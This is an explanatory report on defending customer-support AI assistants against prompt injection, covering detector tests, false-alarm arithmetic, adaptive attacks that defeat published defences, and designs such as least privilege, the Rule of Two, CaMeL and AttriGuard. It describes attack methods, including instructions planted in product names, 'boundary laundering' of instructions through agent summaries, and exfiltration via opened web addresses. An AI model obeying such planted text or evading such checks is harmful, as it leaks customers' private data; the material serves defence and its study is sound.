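Liu tested fifteen detectors on text that agents receive from tools. One source was τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu ran its standard tool calls to collect harmless records, then planted attacks in product names, which an outside seller might write. The table compares five of the detectors. The false-alarm column uses each detector's normal threshold, and the other columns use a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless text. BIPIA is a collection of attacks placed in emails,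 tables and code.

| Detector | False alarms, τ-bench | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.7% | 100.0% | 82.2% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.0% | 57.9% | 69.4% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 11.0% | 52.7% | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 46.2% | 15.2% | 72.2% | 4.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 66.9% | 10.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

A buyer who looked only at BIPIA results would choose PIGuard, which misses almost every attack in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, though not the particular attacks in this test. It also included most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of those attacks and 55.8% of the others, so training on them didn't help. Liu concludes that a detector works best on text in the same form as its training data. Horizon-Labs,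 which did best on both sets of tool outputs, was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions.

The form of the text also affects false alarms. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails but two thirds of the customer-service records. A helpdesk could likewise see a much higher false-alarm rate on the ticket records that a tool returns to the agent than on emails.

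The 100% result calls for caution because Liu used a fixed set of attacks and chose where to plant them. An attacker who knew how the detector worked could do better.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose the invoicing company receives 10,000 messages in a month, and 5 of them are hostile. Its detector catches 99% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and these rates hold for the company's own mail. The expected number of alerts is

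0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 9,995 = 4.95 + 99.95 ≈ 105

Only about 5 of the 105 alerts, or 4.7%, are real attacks. The detector classifies 99% of messages correctly, but so few are hostile that false alarms outnumber real attacks by 20 to 1. A filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.95% of the time. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues that overall accuracy isn't enough to judge a detector, and that developers should measure the detector's performance at a low false-alarm rate.

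With the same 5 attacks and the same 99% catch rate, the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| Honest messages wrongly flagged | Total alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,004 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 105 | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 15 | 33% |
| 0.01% | 6 | 83% |

The effect of false alarms also depends on what the company does with flagged tickets. If the software keeps them away from the assistant and staff read them as they did before, 105 tickets a month is a small burden. If the software rejects them, about 100 honest customers a month get no answer.

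False alarms are more likely when a search retrieves several tickets. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest tickets and its errors are independent, an employee's question that retrieves ten honest tickets has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of triggering at least one alert. A system that stops the whole task after any alert would fail on about one in ten such questions.

### Honest customers who write like attackers

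A 1% false-alarm rate may be optimistic for support mail. Customers write commands, such as "cancel my order" or "ignore my last email." They paste error logs, code and database queries, and quote manual instructions that didn't work. A customer who reports a prompt injection attack may quote the attack itself.

In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) tested detectors on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts containing words that are common in attacks. A detector trained on two collections of attacks flagged 65.2% of the texts. The researchers found that technical instructions and discussions of security or software platforms, both normal subjects for a support desk, accounted for more than half of the detectors' false alarms.

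Raising the detection threshold was a poor way to reduce false alarms. At a setting that flagged about 5% of the harmless texts in NotInject, one detector caught only 36.9% of the attacks in BIPIA. Adding some of the harmless texts to the training data worked much better, and the detector then flagged only 0.6% of the remaining ones. Detection on BIPIA became slightly worse, as measured by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are real. The detector's F1 fell from 0.770 to 0.730, where 1 is a perfect score.

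Shire and Kim's results suggest that training a detector on harmless examples may not prevent false alarms on real mail. One of their detectors had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of harmless, security-related texts from public sources. Training on specially prepared harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples but left most of the false alarms on the public texts. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 10% or less on those texts. Shire and Kim chose difficult material, so the one-third rate isn't an estimate for everyday mail.

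Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, had more success using harmless examples that closely matched their attacks. They studied probes, simple classifiers that use the internal values a language model computes as it reads. In applications included in the training data, false alarms on harmless look-alikes fell from 92–98% to 3–16%. False alarms also stayed low in new applications, but how well the probes detected attacks there varied with the model and how the researchers set the threshold.

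A helpdesk's old tickets are a good source of matched examples because they contain its own customers' commands and logs. Shire and Kim didn't test examples taken from the same source as the difficult texts, so it is reasonable to expect an improvement, but its size is unclear.

### Detecting the stages of an attack

Hashmi and colleagues also tried to detect more than suspicious wording. They used emails from Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, which recorded which stages each email passed, to train separate models that predict whether an email would pass the stages after retrieval. Their system computes a single risk score from these predictions, a general text detector, fixed rules and a check for actions that the email requests but the user didn't.

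They first tested the stage predictions on a random part of the same data they trained on. They then trained on the contest's first phase and tested on the second, which is closer to facing new attacks.

| Prediction | F1, random split | F1, first phase to second |
|---|---|---|
| The email gets past the defence | 0.821 | 0.457 |
| It triggers a tool call | 0.527 | 0.077 |
| It succeeds completely | 0.167 | 0.000 |
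| A tool call has the right address | 0.969 | 0.939 |
| A tool call has the right message | 0.874 | 0.814 |

The researchers conclude that the later stages are easier to predict, and recommend checking the details of a tool call separately. The check is sensible, but these scores are weak evidence for it. Most tool calls probably had the right address, so a model that always predicted this would also get a high F1. The model scored only 0.625 on how often it ranked a call with the right address above one with the wrong address, where guessing would score 0.5.

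The complete system has two thresholds, "review" for sending messages to staff and "strict" for blocking actions. The researchers also compared it with GPT-4.1 mini, a small general model from 2025, acting as a judge.

| Detector | False alarms on NotInject | Attacks caught in NVIDIA's set |
|---|---|---|
| Their system, review | 27.7% | 100% |
| Their system, strict | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.5% | 75.2% |

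NVIDIA's set contains 1,272 attacks on agents in nine fields of work. The strict setting had an average F1 of 0.406 across five test sets, compared with 0.216 for the best of five existing detectors, but it missed almost every attack in NVIDIA's set. GPT-4.1 mini had a higher average than the system but needs a model call for every message, while the system can run cheaply on a company's own computers. The system is vulnerable to an attacker who knows which features lower its score.

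### Logging or blocking in GitLab

GitLab lets group owners choose what its detector does. According to GitLab's June 2026 documentation, the scan runs on the server through HiddenLayer, an outside security company.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| No checks | GitLab doesn't scan or send prompt data to the outside company |
| Log only | GitLab scans and records the result, but the request continues |
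| Interrupt | GitLab scans and blocks any attack it detects |

Prompt scanning on GitLab.com defaults to "Log only", so the model still receives a planted instruction even when the detector correctly identifies it. GitLab's *Add a top-level group setting to control prompt scanning* introduced the setting in December 2025 behind a feature flag, which controls who can use a new function. The August 2026 guardrails documentation still says that GitLab "logs or blocks" detected attempts, so both options seem to be available, although that page doesn't mention the default.

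ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* describes a similar choice between logging and blocking. Administrators can choose either option for individual AI skills, along with a low, medium or high severity level.

Logging flagged messages before blocking any makes sense as a trial. A company can count how many legitimate tickets the detector flags over a few weeks, then decide whether blocking is practical. But someone has to read the log and make that decision. Otherwise, the log won't prevent a theft, though it may help an investigator afterward.

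### Passing on only the necessary data

Software can extract the facts it needs and discard everything else, rather than look for an attack. Yu and colleagues do this with a module called ParseData. Before a tool runs, a language model specifies what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. The model then extracts only that data from the tool's result. If the agent needs a date, for example, it receives the date without the comments stored beside it.

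This doesn't work when the agent needs a long text, such as an email to summarise. For such texts, a second module, CheckTool, shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the software can reject the text or have the model remove the words that caused the call.

In tests on AgentDojo, the two modules together stopped almost all of the strongest attack but also made the agents less useful:

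| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, both modules | Tasks completed without attack, no defence | Tasks completed without attack, both modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 29.8% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 45.4% |

ParseData alone lowered Qwen3 32B's task completion less, to 63.9%. CheckTool sometimes removed essential information by mistake. This could be a particular problem for support mail, because a legitimate request to update an address might also trigger a tool call.

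The method doesn't stop false data in the right format. Yu and colleagues give the example of a payment to a doctor, where planted text supplies the attacker's email address as the doctor's. CheckTool also wouldn't detect text that only falsifies a summary, because that requires no tool call.

### Training the model

Training leaves the ticket unchanged and makes the model less likely to obey instructions planted in it. Shi and colleagues describe how Google did this for Gemini 2.5. They generated conversations involving different tools and private data, then used automated attacks to find planted texts that worked. For each one, they produced a response that carried out the user's request and ignored the attack, and they trained the model on these examples. They report no noticeable loss of ability on other tasks.

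A related approach trains models to rank instructions by source, so that the developer's instructions take priority over text from a tool. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a training dataset for this purpose. Newer models may also be more resistant to attack even without an added defence. *RAISED* (2026), a study of another training method, reports that Qwen3.8-27B without one already had low attack success rates on two agent benchmarks.

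*BrowseSafe++* found that a model may identify planted text when asked to look for it but still follow it while doing another task. A company that uses the same model to screen messages and as the assistant should test both whether it recognises attacks and whether it resists them.

Developers also can't train a support assistant to ignore every request in a ticket, because its job is to handle customers' requests. It has to consider "please resend my invoice" and refuse "send me another customer's invoice", even though both come from the same kind of sender.

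### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests used fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried to break 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks adapted to each one. Their programs generated an attack, scored the result, revised the text and tried again. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a contest.

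The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the papers introducing those defences had mostly reported rates near zero. Spotlighting let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. The success rate against a version of Meta's SecAlign, which relies on training, rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks got past three of the four classifiers more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem.

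Yu and colleagues' method wasn't among the 12 defences, but they did include MELON, which also shows tool results to a model a second time and watches for tool calls. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% when the attacker did. CheckTool's low rates may therefore not hold against an attacker who adapts.

These attackers had large amounts of computing power, and in the automated tests they received the classifier's score after every attempt. The researchers wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. A stranger writing to a support address normally sees no score, but anyone can download many of the detectors and practise against them on their own computer.

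Defenders of filters reply that making attacks harder is still useful. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks, and they recommend detectors as a limited part of a larger defence. Shi and colleagues expect defences to raise an attacker's costs without making attacks impossible. They could build a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10.

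A filter is less of a deterrent when attackers can reuse an email that gets past it. Raising the cost of a working email to $1,000 may deter someone who wants to rob one small company. But if 10,000 companies use the same filter and the same email works on all of them, the cost is ten cents per company.

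## Limiting what the assistant can see and do

If a hostile ticket gets past every filter and the model obeys it, the damage depends on which data and tools the model can reach at that moment. David C says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools, and advises developers to constrain the system with ordinary program code. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) makes this a design rule, under which any untrusted text an agent has read must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

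The invoicing company can apply the rule by asking what the stranger with the failing export could do if he wrote the model's next tool call himself.

### Least privilege for each ticket

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. Companies often set access once for a whole product, so the assistant has the support team's permissions on every ticket. Handling a ticket from a stranger with no account requires far less access.

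The helpdesk could set permissions separately for each ticket. When an employee opens one, the software looks up the requester's account and starts an assistant session that can read only that account. The software supplies the customer number, and the lookup tool has no field where the model could enter one, so the model can't look up anyone else's account. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar limit for a customer service chatbot, which couldn't access another user's data during a session.

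This works only if the software correctly identifies who wrote the message. If an attacker forges a customer's address, the session opens that customer's account. The company can limit the damage by sending replies only to the address in its own customer record, not to a Reply-To address or anyone the sender copied in. It can also withhold account data until the requester has logged in. These measures are less convenient for customers who write from a private address and accountants who act for several clients, because staff have to handle their tickets by hand.

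Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a small company's connector between AI assistants and Proton mailboxes. In the connector's middle setting, the assistant can file, label and draft mail, but the list of tools the model receives leaves out the five that send it. The maker reasons that an attacker can use planted text to argue against a refusal, because a refusal is part of the conversation, but can't persuade the model to use a tool it doesn't have.

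### Keeping outside text away from internal text

An assistant that searches tickets and internal documents together lets a stranger's text influence answers about company policy. The company could keep two search indexes, one for text from outsiders and one for text that only employees wrote, and block any session that has searched the first from searching the second. An employee who asks about the refund policy would then get an answer that no ticket could have changed.

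The label is hard to keep on text that people copy, such as a complaint that an employee pastes into a new issue. An assistant's summary of a ticket is also outside text, because the customer's words shaped it. Treating anything derived from outside text as outside text is safe, but the label then spreads to internal documents, so a report that quotes one complaint would drop out of the internal index until somebody reviewed it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends a comparable filter for internal coding agents, based on who wrote each source, with people reviewing the false positives.

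### The Rule of Two

Meta published the rule on October 31, 2025, and based it partly on Willison's lethal trifecta. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

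Property C includes changing state, so the rule also covers an attacker who wants to delete tickets. Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant, and the last column applies each version to a support desk.

| Properties kept | Limit on the email assistant | Consequence for a support desk |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders | It can't help anyone who writes for the first time |
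| A and C | It has no access to private data or sensitive systems | It can answer general questions but can't look up an account |
| A and B | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Staff have to check its replies |

Most support work fits only the last row. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision by a person or another reliable check. An agent may also change which properties it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. That loss has to be permanent because the web text is still in the prompt.

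The rule is easy to apply, but a company can misjudge which properties its assistant has. An assistant without a mail tool still has property C if its answers can load images from external servers. Some harm also remains possible when an assistant satisfies the rule, such as spam and false information in its answers, which Meta gives as examples.

### Why a summary can pass on an instruction

GitLab recommends splitting a code review agent in two. The reader agent has six tools for examining files and merge requests (proposed code changes) and none for writing. The writer agent, whose only tool posts comments, turns the reader's analysis into a review. GitLab's diagram marks the injection as blocked because the writer never sees the original merge request.

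In GitLab's sample configuration, though, the reader's final answer is free text that goes straight into the writer's prompt. Planted text could make the reader repeat an instruction in its analysis, and the writer might obey it. The writer could only post a comment, but that may be enough to leak private data. If the planted text gets the reader to copy a password from a file into its analysis, the writer will publish the password just by following its developer's instructions. The split prevents either agent from stealing data alone, but a company should still apply the Rule of Two to the pair, because together they can read untrusted text, read private files and publish.

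In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this kind of relay with three agents, each of which kept untrusted text away from the model that chose its actions. The user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of all job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted request to send them to an outside email address. The coordinating agent had the records summarised and included the summary in its order to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole order as its user's words and sent the applicants' details to both the colleague and the outside address. The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next.

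A choice from a fixed list can't carry an injected instruction to the next model. If the model that reads a ticket must answer "billing", "export", "login" or "other", and ordinary code rejects everything else, a hostile ticket can make it choose "billing" for an export problem but can't add a sentence to its output. If the model also picks one of three urgency levels and one of 20 languages, it has 4 × 3 × 20 = 240 possible answers, or slightly less than 8 bits of information. A 500-character summary, by contrast, has room for a complete instruction.

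Other formats fall between these two. A number can be wrong but can't contain an instruction. A 30-character name field could hold a short instruction. An invoice number is safer, because the software can check that it belongs to the requester. The list itself also needs care, since an attacker will choose "refund approved" or "close as spam" if the developer included it.

### Six design patterns

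Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build agents that resist prompt injection. Each prevents the agent from doing arbitrary tasks. The researchers consider this limit necessary because they doubt that general-purpose agents can be made reliably safe with current models.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from ready-made actions and never sees their results | Cause a wrong choice, if it is in the request |
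| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted result | Falsify the result for its own document |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles untrusted text only by a variable name, and a model without tools reads it | Falsify what the variable contains |
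| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and hands untrusted text to models without tools | Falsify values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request from the prompt once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query |

The map-reduce pattern would suit an employee who wants to know how many customers reported failing exports this week. A separate model call reads each ticket and answers yes or no, and ordinary code counts the answers. Instructions in a hostile ticket can change whether that ticket is counted, but can't make the assistant omit another customer's complaint.

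Replies are harder to protect. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an email assistant to answer a message with the information the sender wants. With plan-then-execute, the assistant decides in advance to search the mailbox, write a draft and send it. Planted text can't add a step, but it can influence what the assistant searches for and get private information into the reply, perhaps encoded in invisible characters. The dual LLM pattern has the same weakness, because the model that writes the draft has read the hostile email. Preventing this requires checking where the data in the reply came from and who will receive it.

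### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds such a check to the dual LLM pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend the system, explains its parts. An employee at the invoicing company might ask a CaMeL agent to answer a ticket using the customer's account:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request but not the ticket. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the ticket and the requester's account, has a reply drafted, and sends it.
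2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from the ticket, such as an invoice number, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. It stores the answer in a variable, which the planning model never sees.
4. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value and keeps track of which values it used to compute others.
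5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs policies that check the tags. A policy can block an email that contains private data if the recipient has no right to read it.

The program has no step that would fetch another customer's details, even if the ticket asks for them. If the program fetches an internal note for a legitimate reason, a policy can keep the note out of the reply. The tags also make it possible to tell whose authority lies behind a piece of data, which Hardy's compiler had no way to do.

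*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares CaMeL with other defences, including its own, on AgentDojo. It uses four types of fixed attack and excludes tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow an outsider's text completely. The times are averages for runs under one of these attacks.

| Model and defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Time per task |
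|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 16.9% | 57.6% | 11 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL | 0% | 38.0% | 165 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AttriGuard | 0% | 67.4% | 32 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B, none | 15.5% | 59.8% | 14 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B, CaMeL | 0% | 37.0% | 105 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard | 0% | 54.3% | 41 s |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed about 20 percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended agent. He et al. attribute the loss to planning without seeing the data. They developed a competing defence, so they have an interest in the comparison. Both models are also now old. Peters-Gill's team, which includes one of CaMeL's developers, found that their extended version reduced performance only modestly for the strongest models they tested.

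The policies appear to provide much of CaMeL's protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also proposes a rival system, reports reruns of CaMeL with and without them. Without policies, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded on a model called MiMo-v2.5. With policies, CaMeL blocked every attack but became far less useful. But Peters-Gill and colleagues also left the policies out and measured an attack success rate of only 0.2%, so the result depends heavily on which attacks a test includes.

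That 0.2% comes from a benchmark of several cooperating agents, each protected by CaMeL. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers reduced the rate to zero by sending outside data separately from instructions, so that the next agent's planning model reads only the instructions. The improvement looks small because the benchmark's attacks rarely crossed from one agent to another, but the attack on the applicants' records shows that a suitable attack can cross between agents.

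This design also adds delay. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), processing ten emails with the quarantined model can take more than 10 seconds. At that rate, checking 300 tickets one after another would take over five minutes. The paper recommends storing plans for common requests and using ordinary parsers for structured data, which together cut delay and token use by up to half in internal tests. A support desk does the same few tasks all day, so its developers could write the plans themselves and omit the planning model. Staff would then handle unforeseen requests.

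### AttriGuard: testing what caused a tool call

AttriGuard (He et al., March 2026) is designed to avoid CaMeL's loss of flexibility. The agent reads outside text and plans as usual, but before each tool call the software tests whether that text caused the call.

The software copies the conversation, keeping the user's request and the agent's earlier actions, but has another model rewrite the outside text to make it less commanding. This model turns structured data into ordinary sentences and changes "You should send the report" into "The text states that the report should be sent." The agent then chooses its next action again from the copy. If it makes the same call, the software allows the original. If it doesn't make the call, the software blocks the original and warns the agent about a possible injection. If only the details differ, a third model judges whether the call still fits the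 user's request.

For example, an employee might ask an agent to answer a question about a failing export. The agent would likely look up the customer's export settings with both versions of the ticket, because the employee's request calls for it. It would likely request another customer's account only in response to the ticket's original wording.

He et al. also attacked AttriGuard in 61 cases, using a program that revised the attack text for up to 200 attempts per case. The attacker knew how AttriGuard worked and could see which calls it blocked. Attacks succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama, compared with 82% on Gemini for MELON. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini didn't increase the success rate against AttriGuard. Every successful attack got the agent to open a particular website, usually by mentioning that more information was available there. The agent might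 reasonably have opened the site for its user anyway, so AttriGuard's test found nothing wrong. This exception is worrying for a company whose agent can put private data into a web address.

AttriGuard also excludes two situations that are common at a support desk. It doesn't protect against text that only falsifies a summary, because the agent calls no tool. And it can't help when an employee lets the customer decide what the agent does, for example by typing "do whatever this customer asks", because the customer's request then counts as the employee's own.

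CaMeL has a similar problem with delegation. In the reruns reported in *The LLMbda Calculus*, one task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that turned each instruction in the file into a tool call, so the file's author controlled the agent despite the separation between the two models. Only the policies could then have stopped an attack. Staff therefore need to ask for a specific result, such as a draft answer about exports. The software can enforce this by offering buttons instead of an open text box.

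### What human approval can achieve

GitLab states that, without strict tool restrictions, its chat agents have all three elements of the trifecta and "Security relies primarily on human approval." Users approve only the calls that write data, so the agent may already have collected private information before it asks for approval. The approval screen is then the last chance to notice an attack.

An approver therefore needs to see the recipient's address, the complete text, the full address of every link, and which customers' records the data came from. The program should generate this information from the tool call, because a manipulated model could describe it falsely. It should also remove invisible characters from outgoing text, since the approver can't see them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against exempting internal email from approval, because planted text could make the assistant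 ask a coworker to approve something dangerous.

The approval also has to come from the user. In Considus's connector, the assistant must set a value called "confirmed" before it can send a message, and is supposed to show the user the message first. Considus calls this "a speed bump and not a wall", because a manipulated assistant could set the value without showing the message. An approval button outside the model's control doesn't have this weakness.

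Considus adds a rule that the assistant can write only to addresses it has seen in an email's headers. This stops text planted in a message body from introducing a new recipient. The rule protects a private mailbox better than a support desk, where the attacker's own address is in the ticket's From header.

The main difficulty is volume. Suppose, as before, that the company receives 10,000 messages a month and 5 are hostile. If staff spend 30 seconds approving each reply, they need about 83 hours a month. If the model resists nine out of ten hostile messages, only one draft in 20,000 is dangerous, and staff see one every two months. People who have approved thousands of harmless drafts are unlikely to read the next one closely.

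Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same point about tired reviewers, citing research on mental fatigue and on privacy notices that users find annoying. They don't report how often people approve a hijacked agent's actions, so their work can't be used to calculate how much protection approval adds. Meta also lists a user blindly confirming a warning as a way its rule can fail.

Asking for approval less often is probably the best remedy. One proposal, from He and colleagues, is to request confirmation only for the tool calls that AttriGuard flags. Meta is studying whether other AI agents could take over some approvals, but an overseeing agent that reads the hostile text becomes a target too. Some attacks in the AttriGuard tests included orders not to alter or clean the planted text, though these didn't work.

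### A workable setup for the invoicing company

The company wants its assistant to summarise and sort tickets, draft replies, and help with refunds. These tasks need different access, so one agent with every permission is the wrong starting point.

A model without tools writes each summary from the visible text of a single ticket. The helpdesk shows the summary as plain text next to the original, under a label such as "Summary of the customer's message". If staff save it, the software marks it as outside text. The summary can still be false, so the helpdesk also shows beside it anything the company can look up, such as an invoice amount or a colleague's earlier promise, taken directly from the records. However, the model can't relate the ticket to the customer's earlier ones, so staff have to open those themselves or use an ordinary search.

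For triage, the model picks a topic and an urgency level from fixed lists. None of the options closes a ticket, pays money or hides the ticket from staff. A hostile customer can still get a ticket marked urgent, as anyone can by claiming an emergency, but the company can limit how many urgent tickets one requester may open. New kinds of problems are filed under "other" until someone adds a category.

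Some requests have a ready-made answer, such as resending the latest invoice or a link for changing a password. For these, the model only selects the action. The software carries it out for the requester's own account and sends the result to the address on record. These replies can go out without approval because the worst result is that a customer receives an invoice they didn't ask for. For all other requests, a model without tools drafts a reply from the ticket, the public help articles and the requester's account, and an employee checks and sends it. If ready-made answers cover 60% of the 10,000 messages, checking the remaining 4,000 at 30 seconds each takes about 33 hours a month.

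An employee may still send a draft that contains a false promise, but the draft can't contain another customer's details, because the model never had them. Internal notes shouldn't be in its prompt either. Leaving them out makes some drafts less helpful, for example when a note explains that the developers already know about the failing export. An employee would have to add that herself.

The model can only propose a refund. It selects an invoice from the requester's own list and a reason from a fixed set. The software checks that the customer has paid the invoice and hasn't already received a refund, takes the amount from the billing record, and returns the money only to the original payment method. An employee who can approve refunds of up to €200 sees those records and the original ticket, but not the model's summary. This follows from the May 2026 argument that when an agent can't verify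 a claim, the decision should rest on facts the company can check. Goodwill payments and partial refunds don't fit this process, so staff handle them separately.

| Task | What the model can produce | Worst remaining result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Text for staff | A false summary | No comparison with other tickets |
| Triage | A choice from fixed lists | A ticket in the wrong queue | New problems land under "other" |
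| Ready-made reply | A choice of action | An unnecessary message to the customer on record | Covers only foreseen requests |
| Drafted reply | Text for an employee to send | A false statement that the employee misses | About 33 hours of checking a month |
| Refund | A proposal from the customer's own invoices | An undeserved refund that an employee approves | Unusual refunds need manual work |

The figures are invented, and nobody has tested this combination. Most of its protection comes from the account lookup, the fixed lists and the payment checks, which work the same way however persuasive the ticket is.

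These limits also make attacks easier to notice. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries. At the invoicing company, the software would record every answer outside a fixed list and every invoice number that doesn't belong to the requester. Some of these will be honest mistakes, but several from one sender deserve attention.

The setup protects only the support desk's own assistant. After the Supabase demonstration, the company has good reason to restrict which other programs can read tickets, and some employees will lose tools they find useful as a result.

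### Who is responsible

Atlassian tells customers that using MCP clients (the programs that connect a model to MCP servers) with its products is "a customer-elected action." It warns that AI models are highly susceptible to unexpected instructions, and advises customers to grant minimal access, require human review before any change, vet the sources of their tools and log what the AI does. OpenAI also asks organisations to consider where their agents run and what those agents can access, and says authorisation controls must keep working when an agent is mistaken.

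The vendors have a reasonable case. Atlassian can't know which other tools a customer has connected, whether a support mailbox feeds the customer's Jira projects, or how much a mistaken refund would cost. The MCP client may also come from a different company. Cursor took the same view in replying to Zenity, and left it to users to connect only trusted sources.

David C appears to support it when he writes that no product can fully remove the risk and that the people who own the risk need to understand this. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. But he also calls for careful design and construction, which are largely the vendor's work. His history of SQL injection also suggests that vendors have a large role, since the attacks became rare after a decade of breaches led to better approaches and better defaults, which customers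 don't set.

Customers also can't apply much of Atlassian's advice without the vendors' help. The invoicing company can't limit an assistant to one account per ticket if the vendor's tool accepts any customer number. It can't separate outside text from internal text if the tool returns comments without their authors. Human review depends on whether the client program shows the complete call. A customer who followed the advice may still be exposed if a setting doesn't do what an administrator would expect, as with web search in Rovo.

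It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it can change. Vendors would be responsible for narrow tools, accurate records of origin, safe defaults and settings that work. Customers would be responsible for which systems they connect, who can use them and which decisions they leave to a model. Atlassian's note doesn't address who should bear the loss when both have failed, or what either owes to the person whose account details went to a stranger and who chose neither the assistant nor its permissions.
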